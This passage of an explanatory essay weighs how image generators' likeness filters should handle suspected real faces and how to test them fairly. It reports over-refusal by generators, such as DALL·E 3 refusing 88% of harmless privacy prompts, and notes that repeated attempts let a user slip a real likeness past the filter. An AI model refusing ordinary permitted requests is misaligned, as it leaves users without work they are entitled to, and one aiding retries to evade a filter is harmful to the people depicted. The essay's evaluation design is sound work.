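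Generating a new face instead of refusing makes a false match less harmful to the user. If a replacement is a twentieth as bad for the user as a refusal, the cut-off for an ordinary picture falls from 17% to about 1%. The filter can then be much more cautious, and the user who asked for the bar scene still gets a man having a drink. For this to work, the filter would have to change only the face. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried rewriting prompts to reduce wrongful refusals and found that the rewritten prompts often lost their original meaning.

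Replacement doesn't help anyone who needs a particular face, and it makes it hard for a user illustrating a story to keep the same heroine on every page. It also gives a dishonest user more attempts. If the filter misses 5% of true likenesses and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The company should count the attempts and refuse after a few.

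Besides blocking or allowing a picture, a company can send it to a human reviewer. This is one way of abstaining, which Ferrer and Ramos note can be among the possible decisions. Suppose a review costs 0.3 units, a wrongful block costs 1 and a miss costs 5. For the picture at 9%, allowing it costs 0.45 on average and blocking it costs 0.91, so review is the best choice if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong one time in five, the average cost of review rises to 0.57, and the company would do better to allow the picture without review.

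Reviewers may well be that unreliable on hard cases. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, calculated LRs from the answers that professional face examiners gave in tests with known solutions. In two European tests, pairs that showed the same person had LRs from 0.8 to about 50. For the typical pair with an LR above 1, three-quarters of the examiners chose words that implied stronger evidence than the LR supported. The tests deliberately used difficult pairs, so the examiners may do better on clear portraits. Still, a reviewer who only looks at two faces may add little to a good similarity score.

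Reviewers are more useful for judging what the score leaves out, such as a licence, a joke or Marta's live photographs. They should form their own view before they see whom the filter matched, because the Forensic Science Regulator considers a second check more valuable when the checker doesn't know the first opinion. Reviewing sexual pictures also means showing them to staff, which adds to the harm if the person is real.

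For most companies, it is probably best to combine a ban for sexual pictures, a new face when the user didn't name anyone or upload anyone's picture, the cost rule for everything else, and an appeal for people who need the face they asked for. An appeal can correct only wrongful blocks. Someone whose likeness gets past the filter needs a separate way to complain, because they never see the decision.

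### A fair test

Anyone who wants to compare these rules needs a set of test pictures that includes the hard cases.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* is a good model for part of such a set. Its 1,809 prompts cover 201 subjects, including celebrities, cartoon characters and logos. Some prompts name the subject, some add a description to the name and some give only a description or a string of keywords. Three of the fourteen generators refused about 80% of the prompts that named someone or something. Across all the generators, only 7–8% of the prompts without a name were refused, and about 27% of the prompts without a name produced a recognisable result. But every prompt targeted a protected subject, so the test could not show how often the filters refuse innocent requests.

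Cheng and colleagues measured both errors. They wrote 1,800 harmless prompts that sound suspicious and turned them into 1,785 harmful ones, on subjects from privacy to violence. Generators that handled the harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.9. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy. The study tested older systems, and it tested prompts rather than faces, but a company that published only its success against harmful requests would have hidden these refusals.

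For a likeness filter, the set needs at least these groups.

| Group | How to collect it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people | Prompts that name them, prompts that only describe them, and uploads of their photographs | Block |
| Unlisted doubles | Photographs of real lookalikes and twins who agree to take part | Allow |
| Licensed likenesses | The same picture with valid, expired, withdrawn and missing permission | Allow only with valid permission |
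| Caricatures | Public figures in several drawing styles, from nearly realistic to a few lines | Whatever the company's written policy requires |
| Ordinary faces | Prompts that name and describe nobody in particular | Allow, unless the rule concerns recognisability and a panel recognises someone |

The listed people should range from the very famous to the fairly obscure. For example, *NAMESAKES* (2026) uses over a thousand public figures, chosen to cover the full range of interest in their Wikipedia pages. It pairs each real name with an altered one that looks similar. If a generator draws the right face for the real name and a different face for the altered one, it has probably learned that person's appearance. The altered names would also show whether a blocklist refuses names that only resemble a celebrity's.

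For the licensed pictures, the testers should vary the permission and the information about a picture's origin separately. Otherwise a filter could pass the test by allowing anything with an official-looking label. *Consent as Continuing Governance* varied the two separately, with six states of permission and five systems in use.

Every picture needs two labels, one for how the testers made it and one for the share of viewers who recognise someone in it. Models aren't yet reliable enough to supply the second label. In the guardrails study, the best of 14 openly available models tested as automatic judges was right about 68% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 54% of the time on the same set.

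Testers should report both error rates for each demographic group, which requires many pictures. If a filter wrongly blocks none of 3,000 ordinary faces, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Repeating that test for 18 groups, the number in Geradts's study, takes 54,000 pictures.

Those pictures should come from the company's own generator. Geradts had to discard 70% of one generator's West African faces because they were too similar to one another, compared with 26% of its Northern European ones. A forensic laboratory has to treat this similarity as a distortion because it comes from the generator, not from real people. A filter's operator, however, has to account for it, since users who ask for West African faces will get those similar faces and the false matches that come with them.

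The testers also have to count the pictures in which the software finds no face. At its default setting, the commercial system in Geradts's study found no face in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces. If testers leave these pictures out, a filter that fails to detect a listed person in a crowd gets a better result than one that detects him but gives him too low a similarity score.

An evaluation has to weight a filter's error rates by how often each kind of picture occurs in real use. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the pictures that depict someone on its list and wrongly blocks 0.5% of all others. In a million ordinary pictures, of which 1,000 depict someone on the list, it makes 50 misses and 4,995 wrongful blocks. If a miss is 5 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the total harm, measured in wrongful blocks, is 5,245 with the filter and 5,000 without it. If a miss is 100 times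 as harmful, the filter reduces the total from 100,000 to 9,995.
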